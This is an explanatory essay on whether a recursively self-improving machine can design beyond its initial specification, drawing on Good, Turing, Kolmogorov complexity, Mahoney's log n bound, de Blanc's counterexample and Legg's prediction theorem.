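# Whether a self-improving machine can design beyond its initial specification

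## The claim that a machine cannot design more than it was given

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway rise in machine intelligence in which each machine designs a more capable successor. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make. He had already used the word "explosion" in a 1959 IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, for the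 point at which people set a good enough machine to work on designing a better one.

There are many practical reasons to doubt that a self-improving machine will design beyond its initial specification. One objection is that it is impossible even in principle, because the later designs would contain information that nobody put into the first machine, and no machine can create information from nothing.

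In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers spells out the step that carries Good's argument from one machine to the next. Chalmers supposes that people build a machine more intelligent than any human. It will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design a machine more intelligent than the best that humans can design. Since humans designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to each machine after it.

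Chalmers says the sequence will follow only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, disinclination and active prevention, which stop a system from using a capacity it has. The information objection is not a defeater in this sense, because if it is right, no machine has the capacity to begin with, and Good's sequence fails at its first step. Chalmers also distinguishes intelligence from speed, so a machine running the same program twice as fast does not count as more intelligent. Faster chips alone therefore do not settle the dispute, which is about better designs.

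Recursive self-improvement, the process that would drive an intelligence explosion, occurs when a system improves itself or its successor, including its ability to make further improvements. A spam filter that learns to catch more spam does not qualify, because it gets no better at improving spam filters. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, borrow a scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The lowest level is self-modification, as when a computer virus alters its own code without necessarily working any better. Weak recursive self-improvement raises performance within a fixed algorithmic framework and runs into diminishing returns. The strong form improves the improving mechanism itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang judged in July 2026 that no deployed system had convincingly reached the strong form.

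"Improvement" also needs a test of what is better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines a system as improving only relative to something that scores the candidates. Such a test is broadly called a verifier, and it can be a proof checker, the rules of a game or an experiment. In nearly all the surveyed work, the system improves against a test it cannot change.

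A self-improving system may be a whole research arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, so long as the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that a single program rewriting its own source code is too narrow a picture. The mathematical model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also allows for human researchers inside the system. *When AI builds itself*, by the AI company Anthropic, defines self-improvement more narrowly, as an AI system designing and developing its successor fully autonomously. By that standard the company was "not there yet" in mid-2026. Its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase that May, but people were still much better at choosing the goals.

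The objection depends on what a system has at the start and what reaches it afterwards, so it matters what counts as part of the system. The engineers' goals are outside input if the system is the model alone, but not if it is the whole company.

### The objection in three premises

A system's initial specification is everything it has at the start, including its program, parameters and stored data. The objection is that a machine cannot design more than this specification gave it.

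1. No process outputs more information than its program and inputs contain.
2. A self-improving machine gets no new input that matters.
3. A more capable design contains more information than a less capable one.

Therefore no machine can improve beyond what its initial specification allows.

In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) made a short version of this claim on the SL4 mailing list. J. Storrs Hall has written about a related objection under the name "bootstrap fallacy".

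The conclusion allows a machine to improve, but only up to a limit. Let S be the initial specification and Dₙ the design produced in the nth generation. If nothing relevant comes in from outside, the whole chain, however long, is one process that starts from S. Premise 1 then implies that Dₙ contains no more information than S, whatever n is. Premise 3 implies that capability is limited too, because every gain in capability uses some information and S contains a limited amount. A first machine with a large library in its memory might still improve a good deal by digesting the library, but it would stop once its designs had used up the information in S.

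The argument needs all three premises. Without premise 1 there would be no ceiling, and without premise 2 the ceiling would rise as the machine learned. Without premise 3, a successor could be better than its maker while containing no more information.

A defender of the objection needs the qualification "that matters" in Premise 2, because every real machine receives something from outside, such as electricity, clock ticks or users' typing. A strictly closed system receives no data, feedback or random input from outside once it has started. Premise 2 in effect claims that a self-improving machine is close enough to a closed system for the difference to be negligible.

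In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) use "closed" differently, to describe a loop in which the training targets, the evaluators and the evidence all come from the same family of models. By that definition, a chess program that learns by playing against itself is not closed, because the rules and the win condition are fixed independently of how the program currently plays. Under the stricter definition, the program is closed if it generates its own random numbers by formula, because the rules are part of the initial specification and the program receives nothing after it starts.

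Zenil and colleagues make a second distinction, between working without people and working without input, that applies on either usage. A machine could run for years with no human help while reading instruments, querying databases and carrying out experiments. A closed system could do none of these things. The image of a machine "improving itself" tends to blur this distinction.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

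Much of the objection's appeal comes from ordinary experience. A car factory is more complicated than a car, and John von Neumann, whose work Zhang and colleagues discuss, was struck by how machines seem to make only things simpler than themselves. Computers strengthen this impression because people write the program and the computer carries it out, so it seems natural to credit the people with whatever is clever in the result.

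Ada Lovelace made this claim in her notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a general-purpose mechanical computer, before any such computer existed. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions" to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She was warning against exaggerated ideas of the machine's powers, but she still expected it to produce results that people did not already know. The same notes set out the steps by which it could compute the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that matters in analysis, without end, including values far too laborious to work out by hand. But she denied that the engine could supply the method itself. This makes her remark relevant to self-improvement, because a better design for a machine is closer to a new method than to one more number in a table.

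Alan Turing (1950) answered Lovelace a century later, in the paper that proposed the imitation game as a test for machine thought. He first observed that she was describing the evidence she had. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed and a suitable program, it could mimic any machine that works in discrete steps, including any that could think for itself. Her remark therefore went beyond what she could know if it is read as a claim about all possible programs.

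Turing then took up two variants of the objection, the first being that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied by asking who can be certain that their own original work was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching, or the effect of following well-known general principles. His reply shows that a standard strict enough to exclude every machine may exclude people as well, but it does not show that machines originate anything.

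The other variant is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing reported that machines surprised him all the time, usually because he had calculated in a hurry. He expected his critics to answer that the surprise was a creative act of his own and no credit to the machine, and he doubted the exchange would get much further. But he also thought the complaint rested on a mistake. People assume that as soon as a mind has a fact, it also has all the fact's consequences, and so they conclude that there is no virtue in merely working them out. As an example, elsewhere in the paper he described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, which answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one.

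This makes it less clear what "contain" means in premise 1 of the information objection. Turing's program in one sense contained every reply it would ever give, but nobody had those replies until the machine computed them.

Turing's more constructive answer was the learning machine. He suggested programming something like a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. He compared minds to atomic piles. When a neutron enters a pile below the critical size, it causes a disturbance that dies away, and ideas die away similarly in most human minds. In a few minds, one idea sets off a whole theory, and Turing asked whether a machine could be "supercritical" in the same way. He made no great claim for the comparison, which he classed among "recitations tending to produce belief".

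The child machine is not a counterexample to the objection as it stands, because it has a teacher and so is not a closed system. Turing wrote that if the teacher can use only rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments applied. He gave the example of a child who has to discover the text of a poem through something like Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no", and who would end up very sore. Turing therefore wanted other channels, such as a symbolic language for giving orders. His pupil improves on its initial program, but with the help of input that premise 2 rules out.

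### Measuring information

Turing's estimate treats information as something one can count, and so does the objection. There is more than one way to count it.

Shannon information, named after the engineer Claude Shannon, is the reduction in uncertainty that a message brings. The starting point is the uncertainty, or entropy, of a source X that produces each possible outcome x with probability p(x):

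H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because its tosses are easier to guess. If someone learns Y, which has some connection to X, the information that Y gives about X is the drop in uncertainty:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains when Y is known. These quantities are defined for a source and its probabilities, so strictly speaking, a single string has no Shannon information until someone specifies what other strings were possible.

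The data-processing inequality is a theorem about this quantity. Suppose that Y depends on X, and that Z comes from Y by some further processing with no other access to X. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Say X is the toss of a fair coin and Y is a report of it over a bad telephone line that reverses the result one time in ten. The report carries about 0.53 bits about the toss. If the listener passes it on over another line just as bad, the final report carries about 0.32 bits. No processing of the first report, by person or machine, can yield more than 0.53 bits about the toss.

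Zenil and colleagues state the version that applies to a learner. Let M be an unknown mechanism, D the learner's observations, B its background knowledge and Y its output. Then I(M;Y) ≤ I(M;D,B), so the output cannot contain more information about the mechanism than the observations and background knowledge together. The inequality limits only information about the mechanism, and the output can still be arbitrarily long, varied or useful. For example, adding a page of random digits to a weather report makes it longer and less predictable without giving the reader any more information about the weather.

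Kolmogorov complexity does without probabilities and applies to individual objects. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given object x on a fixed universal computer U:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

where |p| is the length of the program p. Changing the computer, or the programming language, shifts the answer by at most a constant that does not depend on x. A string with a pattern has a low complexity, because a short program can exploit the pattern. There is one awkward fact about the measure: no program can compute it in general. One can show that K(x) is *at most* some number by exhibiting a program of that length, but a shorter program might always turn up.

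Neither measure depends on whether the thing described is useful. The biologist Jack Szostak introduced functional information in 2003 to fill that gap, with RNA molecules in mind, and *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (Hazen and colleagues, 2007) extended it to other systems. The paper illustrates the need for it with a fertilised egg, a living animal and a dead one, which all have the same genome but differ greatly in what they can do.

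To use the measure, one first picks a function x and a way to score how well a configuration performs it. Let Eₓ be some level of performance, and let F(Eₓ) be the fraction of all possible configurations that reach at least that level. Then

I(Eₓ) = −log₂ F(Eₓ)

The functional information is zero if every configuration reaches the level. If only one of N configurations does, the functional information is log₂ N, the number of bits needed to single it out.

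Hazen and colleagues illustrate this with ten-letter messages to a fire department. There are 26¹⁰ possible messages, or roughly 140 trillion. They guess that about a thousand of them, such as FIREONMAIN or MAINSTFIRE, would promptly bring a fire engine to about the right place. They put the functional information of such a message at about 36 bits, though these figures give about 37.

Whoever does the measuring chooses the function, and the same molecule can score high for catalysing one reaction and zero for another. The function need not be a purpose anyone has in mind. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* counts mere stability as a function, so one could score a sand dune by how hard it is to disrupt.

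### Four strings

The table gives rough values, in bits, for four strings of bits: a million zeros, the record of a million fair coin flips, the first million binary digits of pi, and a working program that sorts any list. The program is assumed to be 200 characters long at 8 bits each, or 1,600 bits in total. The Shannon column is for a reader who knows how often 0 and 1 occur in each string but has noticed no other pattern. In the last column, the function is sorting lists.

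| String | Shannon information | Kolmogorov complexity | Functional information for sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | 0 | about 130 or less | 0 |
| A million coin flips | 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | 0 |
| A million digits of pi | about 1,000,000 | about 2,000 or less | 0 |
| Sorting program | at most 1,600 | about 1,600 or less | above 0, at most 1,600 |

The measures rank the strings in three different orders. Shannon's measure puts pi in a tie for first place with the coin flips, because zeros and ones are about equally common among its binary digits and a reader who does not recognise the number finds each new digit as hard to guess as a coin toss. For a reader who did recognise it, the same string would hold no uncertainty, and the figure would drop to zero.

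The digits of pi have a far lower Kolmogorov complexity than the coin flips. A program to compute them fits into 250 characters, or 2,000 bits, and the program for the zeros is even shorter. In Python, print('0'*10**6) takes sixteen characters. A record of fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to its full length, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in half a million has a program at least twenty bits shorter than itself.

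When the function is sorting, functional information distinguishes the only string that sorts anything from the others. To make the lengths equal, we can put the sorting program at the start of a million-bit tape too and have the computer ignore everything after it. One tape in 2¹⁶⁰⁰ begins with exactly this program, so its functional information is at most 1,600 bits. The true figure must be lower, because tapes that begin with any of the many other sorting programs also count. The filler after the program adds nothing. Hazen and colleagues noticed the same with their fire messages, in which the first 22 letters give the fire and the street corner and the rest don't matter.

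The tapes' ranking by functional information depends on the function chosen. If the task is to give pi to a million binary places without a mistake, only one tape in 2 to the power of a million succeeds, so the pi tape has a million bits of functional information and the sorting program has none. If the task is to open a lock whose key is the coin-flip record, the coin-flip tape ranks highest.

### Which measure fits a design

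The part of a design's description that matters for this objection is the part that makes the thing work well, which can be called design information. Of the measures above, functional information comes closest to it. Functional information excludes the random filler at the end of the tape, whereas the Kolmogorov complexity of the whole tape includes nearly all of it. It also increases with how well the design works. Far fewer programs can sort a million items within a second than can sort them eventually, so a fast program has more functional information than a slow one, even if its text is no longer.

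Functional information is an imperfect fit because it measures how rare a level of performance is, not how hard such a design is to find or where it came from. It is also very hard to calculate, because one needs to know how well *all* the possible configurations perform. An RNA strand of 100 units can take 4¹⁰⁰ forms, about 10⁶⁰, while the experiments that Hazen and colleagues mention start from about 10¹⁴ random strands. The calculation was easier in Avida, a software world of small self-copying programs, where they could generate ten million random programs and see what each could do. Nobody can do anything comparable for the space of possible AI systems.

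For a self-improving machine, we must also decide which function to score. The natural candidate is intelligence, or skill at designing machines. Chalmers concedes that Good's argument assumes some measure of intelligence that can compare different systems. Premise 3 depends on the same assumption, since "more capable" has no definite meaning without it. Doubts about whether intelligence is a single measurable thing therefore count against the objection as much as against Good's argument.

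The word "information" appears in premises 1 and 3, and the argument is valid only if it means the same in both. If it means Kolmogorov complexity, premise 1 sounds plausible, since a program that prints a string is a description of that string. But a defender of premise 3 then has to account for the coin-flip tape, which does nothing even though it is about as complex as a tape of its length can be. If "information" instead means functional information, premise 3 is close to true by construction, because raising the standard can only shrink the fraction of configurations that meet it. Premise 1 is then harder to defend. The data-processing inequality is not enough to support it, because that theorem is about how much can be learned about a source from an output. A defender would also have to account for the short program for pi, which takes up about 2,000 bits but prints a tape that has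 a million bits of functional information for the task of reciting pi.

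## Why a program cannot output something much more complex than itself

If information means Kolmogorov complexity, premise 1 of the objection is very nearly a theorem. Let p be a program, x its input and p(x) whatever it prints before it halts. Then

K(p(x)) ≤ K(p) + K(x) + c

where c is a constant that depends on the computer but not on p or x. Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* lists this among the basic properties of the measure, and the proof is short.

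A program that prints p(x) can be built by taking the shortest program that prints the text of p, which is K(p) bits long by definition, adding the shortest program that prints x, which is K(x) bits long, and putting a few instructions in front of both. The instructions make the computer run both programs, store their outputs, and then run the first output as a program with the second as its input. The combined program's length is K(p) + K(x) plus the length of the instructions, which are the same for every p and x. The shortest program that prints p(x) may be shorter than this one but cannot be longer, so the theorem gives only an upper bound on K(p(x)).

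The proof doesn't explain how the computer knows where the first program stops and the second starts, since a string of zeros and ones has no spare symbol to mark the place. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, describe the standard trick of writing the first program's length in front of it, with an extra zero before each digit to show where the length ends. For a program of a million bits, this adds 41 bits. If the computer accepts only programs that mark their own end, these extra bits are unnecessary and the inequality holds as written.

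The theorem does not specify the size of c, but the instructions would fill only a few lines in most programming languages. The choice of computer matters more. Andrei Kolmogorov expected reasonable choices to change the complexity of a text by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, in a passage that Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote. A few hundred bits is little compared with the text of *War and Peace*.

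Peter Gács's *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) include a related result. Suppose a program turns a string x into a new string, and y is a third string to be described. The new string can shorten the description of y by more than x does, but the extra saving is at most the number of bits needed to describe the program. If x is everything a machine knows and y is the blueprint of a much better machine, then processing x hardly reduces the information still needed to describe y.

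### De Blanc's model number

In June 2008 Mahoney asked the SL4 mailing list whether anyone had a model of recursive self-improvement, meaning a simulated world in which agents make themselves more intelligent. He ruled out genetic algorithms, in which a test from outside picks the winners, and he ruled out agents that receive advice on how to improve. Among the arguments against such a model he listed the claim that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer, cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. (Algorithmic complexity is another name for Kolmogorov complexity.)

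A week later, another list member assumed this claim was true, and Peter de Blanc replied that it is false. He imagined a machine that stores a model number in its memory and prints a copy of itself, identical except that the copy's model number is one higher.

1. Machine 1 prints machine 2, machine 2 prints machine 3, and so on without end. No two of them are identical, because each has its own model number.
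2. Let k be the complexity of machine 1. Only finitely many machines have a complexity of k or less, because each needs a program of its own, and there are only 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 strings of k bits or fewer.
3. An endless series of different machines cannot fit into a finite set, so some machine in the series has a complexity greater than k. Let machine N be the first one that does.
4. N is not 1, since machine 1 has a complexity of exactly k. So there is a machine N − 1, and because N is the first to exceed k, the complexity of machine N − 1 is at most k.
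5. Machine N − 1 prints machine N, which is therefore more complex than the machine that printed it.

This refutes the claim on Mahoney's list but not the theorem, because the constant c allows a small increase in complexity. A machine can add one to a number without already containing the sum, and the instructions for adding take a few bits that the machine's shortest description may not include. The complexity of de Blanc's machines also does not rise steadily. Machine 1,048,576 is simpler than most of its neighbours because its number has a short description, "2 to the power of 20".

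Thomas McCabe answered that de Blanc was right but that this "isn't really the point". He cited the theorem but said that Kolmogorov complexity is not what people care about in a machine. A billion PCs are hardly more complex than one, since describing them takes only a description of one PC and the number of copies, but they can do far more work. He added that any real device takes in hugely complex input, which in his view made the whole issue moot. The point about PCs is an objection to premise 3 and the point about input is an objection to premise 2, but neither refutes premise 1.

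It is less obvious that premise 1 holds given de Blanc's loophole, which a self-improving machine would use in every generation. If each machine may exceed its maker's complexity by c bits, a billion generations may add a billion times c bits, and the theorem would not seriously limit the chain as a whole.

### Mahoney's model and the log n bound

Mahoney closed this gap himself with a formal model of recursive self-improvement, in a draft paper he announced to the list in September 2008. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes the model.

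In the model, P(t) is the number that program P outputs when run on input t for at most t steps, or 0 if it has not finished by then. A goal is a function G that scores every such number. P has the goal G if extra time never lowers its score and eventually raises it.

Program Q improves on P if both have goal G and Q scores higher at some time limit. (Yampolskiy lists a further condition that, as printed, contradicts this one. The intended condition is presumably that P does not retake the lead later.) An improving sequence is an endless series of programs P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, each improving on the one before.

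The definitions so far don't specify where the programs come from, so Mahoney adds a special input, −1, on which a program prints another program. P₁ is recursively self-improving if Pᵢ(−1) = Pᵢ₊₁ for every i and the programs form an improving sequence.

*Artificial Superintelligence* (Reddy, 2020) repeats these definitions and gives the example of a program that looks for large prime numbers within t steps. The program could vary its own source code and test whether the changed versions find larger primes. G would be the number found if it is prime, and 0 otherwise.

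De Blanc's machine satisfies the definition with only one change. Machine i prints the number t + i when it has t steps, and the goal is to print large numbers. Every machine therefore beats its predecessor, forever, though only the model number changes. Mahoney called his own example "rather trivial", but in *The Future of AI* (2025) he still says he has shown that even very simple programs can recursively self-improve. The model allows endless self-improvement but limits how complex the improved programs can become.

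According to Yampolskiy, Mahoney proved that the complexity of the nth program grows no faster than the logarithm of n. One can derive this in the same way as the theorem above. Write a program that contains a shortest description of P₁ and a shortest description of the number n. It runs P₁ on the input −1, takes the program that comes out, runs that one on −1, and continues until it has Pₙ, which it prints. So

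K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + K(n) + c

The constant now appears only once. The instructions for the loop need writing down only once, however many times the computer goes round it. The only part of the bound that grows is K(n), the cost of saying when to stop, and Hutter gives a limit for that:

K(n) ≤ log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + a constant

For a billion generations, log₂ n is about 30 and the second term is about 10. (Roughly, the 30 bits encode the number of generations and the 10 mark where that number ends.) The latest program can therefore be about 40 bits more complex than the first, plus a constant. Forty bits is five characters of program text at 8 bits each. For a trillion generations, the figure is about 50 bits.

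This bound grows without limit as n does, because it includes log n. But leaving the constant aside, a machine would need at least about 2⁹⁸⁰ generations, a number with 296 digits, to gain 1,000 bits this way.

*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) derives the same bound for any closed system that rewrites itself, since its state after n steps follows from its starting state and n. Yampolskiy infers from Mahoney's result that only a very limited gain in knowledge would be possible in practice. This goes further than the proof, which bounds the length of descriptions and would limit knowledge only if more knowledge always required a longer shortest description.

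### What breaks the bound and what does not

The derivation works because P₁ and n determine everything that happens in the chain, so anyone who has both could rerun it and get the same Pₙ. One can test whether a feature of a machine breaks the bound by asking whether this rerun would still succeed.

This limit would not hold for a machine that uses random bits. If a machine tosses a coin a million times and writes the results into its successor, a second run gives a different successor. A description of the first successor therefore has to include the tosses, which raises its complexity by about a million bits. Random-looking numbers from a formula do not have this effect, since a rerun would produce the same ones.

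In another message of June 2008, Mahoney proposed a model with real randomness, in which a chess program makes a randomly altered copy of itself and plays against it, and the loser is deleted. This arrangement escapes the log n bound, and Mahoney's doubts were about the test rather than complexity. The altered copy might not follow the rules, he pointed out, and the programs might one day solve chess completely, leaving nothing to improve. He was also dissatisfied with harder and harder puzzles, such as factoring ever larger numbers, because nobody has proved that these puzzles are hard.

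Outside data also let a program output something much more complex than itself, because the theorem's bound includes the complexity of the input. A comment on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* gives the extreme case of an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Its own complexity is fixed and modest, but it can behave like a program of any complexity if somebody supplies that program as data. Even a machine that receives only one unpredictable bit from outside in each generation has taken in a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, after a billion generations, and its latest version could contain them all. Zenil and colleagues similarly argue that when a system learns mostly from its own output, the total corrective effect of outside evidence can be unlimited even if its share in each generation shrinks towards zero.

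Outside information can also enter through a choice among a program's outputs. A very short program can print every string of a million bits. Every design that fits into a million bits is somewhere in that output, but picking out a particular one generally takes about a million bits. A part can therefore be far more complex than the whole. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* applies this to the universe. A few hundred bits of physical law might be enough to generate all of it, but specifying the Earth alone would also require saying where in the universe it is. So if a self-improving program generates 1,024 candidate successors and an engineer picks one, the engineer's choice adds at most 10 bits. If the program picks one by a rule it already has, the choice adds no information, because a rerun would pick the same one.

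The bound holds even if the machine spends centuries on reasoning, search and simulation between one generation and the next, because the loop repeats all of it without needing a longer description. Yudkowsky imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms, about as many as have ever lived on Earth by one estimate, makes them compete for a set number of generations and prints the winner. The winner may look extremely intricate, but it is no more complex than the program that specifies the tournament. A few million random changes made from outside the simulation would greatly increase the complexity, but changes that followed a compact rule for what is good would add little more than the rule.

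A machine cannot escape this limit by rewriting its own code. A list member who signed as Denis (2008), in *A model of RSI*, told Mahoney that "rewriting itself" is an illusion, because there is no real difference between a program and its data. A program that seems to change itself is a fixed machine changing the contents of its memory. Mahoney agreed that one cannot tell code from data, and conceded that, by the definitions in his paper, a self-rewriting program is no different from a simple program that would score higher if it had more time. The same goes for computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Without outside input, its starting code and the number of steps determine every rewrite it will make.

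Hegelich and colleagues note that coupling a finite number of finite agents does not remove the bound. One program can contain all the agents' starting descriptions and run them in turn, so the group is limited in the same way as a single machine. Hegelich and colleagues also argue that open-ended intelligence requires a lasting external memory. Under this measure, such a memory helps only if something other than the agents writes to it.

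So premise 1 holds almost exactly for a closed deterministic machine, if information means Kolmogorov complexity. De Blanc's correction weakens the premise only by a constant plus the logarithm of the number of generations, which is too little to answer the objection to self-improving machines.

But Kolmogorov complexity does not measure running time. The short program that prints Pₙ may have to repeat a thousand years of computation, yet it counts as no more complex than a program of the same length that finishes in a second. Yampolskiy describes running an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, on its own source code. It might become 20 per cent faster on the first pass and 3 per cent faster on the second, and after a few more passes it would stop improving. The final compiler is faster than the original but has almost the same complexity.

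*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) counts improvement as recursive only if a successor achieves a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer needed, or a greater one with the same resources. This definition implies a limit that doesn't depend on how many bits it takes to describe the machines. If the first machine needs w steps to make an improvement of a given size, later machines can cut that number at most w − 1 times, because each cut saves at least one step. After that, they can progress only by making larger improvements or taking on larger problems.

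The measure doesn't depend on usefulness either. A successor with a million coin tosses stored in its memory far exceeds the log n bound but is no better than its maker.

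## Whether a more capable machine must contain more information

Premise 3 is that a better machine always contains more information. The converse is false, because a machine can contain more information than its maker without being any better. Anton Troynikov (@atroyn) argued for the premise on Twitter, and *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes and answers his argument.

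1. Intelligence is the ability to predict the world correctly from the available information.
2. Every program that makes predictions has a Kolmogorov complexity.
3. A more intelligent program captures more of the world's complexity in its predictions, so it must be more complex itself.
4. For recursive self-improvement, a program p₁ would have to write a better predictor p₂, which by step 3 is more complex than p₁.
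5. No program can write one more complex than itself, so recursive self-improvement is impossible.

Step 5 repeats premise 1, which is true to within a few bits for a closed deterministic machine. Step 1 defines intelligence narrowly, but Good's supporters could accept this definition, since anyone who designs machines has to predict how the designs will perform. The remaining step to examine is step 3.

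Troynikov defends step 3 by contradiction. If a less complex program p₀ predicted the world as well as p₁, Troynikov argues, this would contradict the assumption that k₁, the complexity of p₁, is the minimal expression of intelligence at that level.

### Short programs that predict well

The reply on the forum LessWrong is that a predictor is a function from observations to predictions, and a full description of it must include its mistakes. Mistakes without a pattern take many bits to describe. Suppose someone takes a good program for forecasting rain and adds a list of a million coin tosses, one per day, with an instruction to reverse the forecast whenever the coin landed heads. The new program is about a million bits more complex, but its forecasts are no better than guessing for the million days the list covers.

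A comment on the post gives the less contrived example of a ball thrown on the Moon. One program stores a hundred measured points of the ball's path and draws straight lines between them. Another stores the ball's starting position, velocity and the strength of the Moon's gravity, and computes a parabola. The second program needs less data and predicts better.

The post's main example is an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which gives every hypothesis a probability in advance (the prior) and revises these probabilities as evidence comes in. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every hypothesis a computer can express. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains it by imagining a universal computer that receives coin flips as its program. The probability that its output begins with a string x is

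M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, leaving out those that merely add padding to a shorter one. A program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much, so the predictor favours simple explanations without ruling out complicated ones that fit. To predict the bit after x, one compares M(x0) with M(x1).

This definition takes a few lines, but the predictor eventually learns any pattern that a computer can generate. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* cites Solomonoff's result on how fast it learns. The sum of the squared differences between its probabilities and the true ones, over the whole sequence, cannot exceed the Kolmogorov complexity of the true distribution.

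But no program can compute M exactly. The sum has infinitely many terms, and a program can approach its value from below but cannot compute how close it is. The LessWrong post notes in an aside that one would also need some approximation scheme. Any buildable machine must use a computable predictor, and the case for premise 3 is stronger for those predictors.

### Whether the first machine is already as short as possible

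Troynikov's defence of step 3 also has a gap unrelated to Solomonoff. The number k₁ is the length of the shortest program that behaves exactly like p₁, so a much shorter program that behaves differently might, without contradiction, predict just as well.

Several comments on the post suggest that Troynikov assumed p₁ was the shortest program of any kind at its level. Under that assumption, the argument nearly works. If p₁ is the best predictor among all programs up to its own length, any better predictor must be longer, and p₁'s length can exceed its complexity by only a few bits.

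It is strange to assume that a first machine written by people has no slack, meaning that no shorter program predicts equally well. Suppose the machine has a complexity of 80 billion bits (10 gigabytes) and the shortest program that predicts equally well has 8 billion. Premise 1 then does not rule out the machine writing better programs of 10 billion or 50 billion bits. Nobody could check that a machine had no slack, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. One commenter adds that even a predictor with no slack might do something we would call recursive self-improvement while making its predictions, for instance by writing and running better programs.

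### Legg's theorem

Shane Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved something close to step 3 for predictors that a program can compute. In Legg's set-up, a predictor reads any finite string of zeros and ones and always halts with a guess at the next bit. It learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. It may use unlimited time, memory and data. Suppose that a predictor p can learn every computable sequence with a complexity of n bits or less. Then

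K(p) ≥ n − c

where c is a constant that does not depend on p or n. A predictor that can learn *everything* up to a high complexity must therefore be complex itself.

The proof constructs a sequence on which p is always wrong, by making each bit the opposite of p's guess from the bits before it. If p always guesses 0, the sequence is 1111... If p starts with 0 and then guesses that each bit will repeat the last, the sequence is 101010... A program can generate the sequence by running p and reversing every guess, so the sequence is at most c bits more complex than p. But p never learns the sequence, so the sequence's complexity must be above n, and p's complexity must be above n − c. This also holds if p guesses randomly, because the program that generates the sequence can compute p's probabilities and choose the less likely bit each time.

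So premise 3 is true for one measure of capability, the level of complexity up to which a machine can learn every sequence. A closed deterministic machine that rewrote itself for a billion generations could raise that level to at most about 40 bits, plus a constant, above the complexity of the first machine.

This measure is demanding, because a single failure at a given level of complexity keeps a predictor below it. Legg also shows that a simple predictor can learn sequences far more complex than itself. A gigabyte of random data repeated forever has a complexity of about 8 billion bits, but a short program can learn the sequence by storing what it reads, finding the point where the data start again and copying from there. The theorem counts only the complexity the program has before it reads anything. Once the program has read the first gigabyte, it has 8 billion bits in memory that were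 not in its initial specification. A machine that can observe the world can get much of its complexity this way.

The sequences that require a complex predictor are also very peculiar. According to Legg, one short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program, from some point on, produces the nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After reading n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. It discards those whose output doesn't match what it has read, then takes the first remaining program in a fixed order and guesses the bit that program printed next. It eventually discards every wrong program ahead of the right one, and from then on every guess is correct. The sequence built to defeat this predictor is not a counterexample, because generating it means running the predictor, which takes far more than 2ⁿ steps.

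By the 300th bit, 2ⁿ is already about 10⁹⁰ steps. Legg says that sequences outside this class are practically impossible to compute. If a computer could simulate the world's regularities in less time than that, the theorem gives no reason to think that predicting them takes a complex program.

Prediction also takes computing time. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied a computable relative of Solomonoff's prior that divides each program's weight by its running time. A program that takes 1,024 times as long loses as much weight as one ten bits longer. If a program that runs in polynomial time generates the sequence, the number of wrong guesses grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. But even for such a sequence, the known method of computing the prior takes exponential time, so it is practical only for short sequences.

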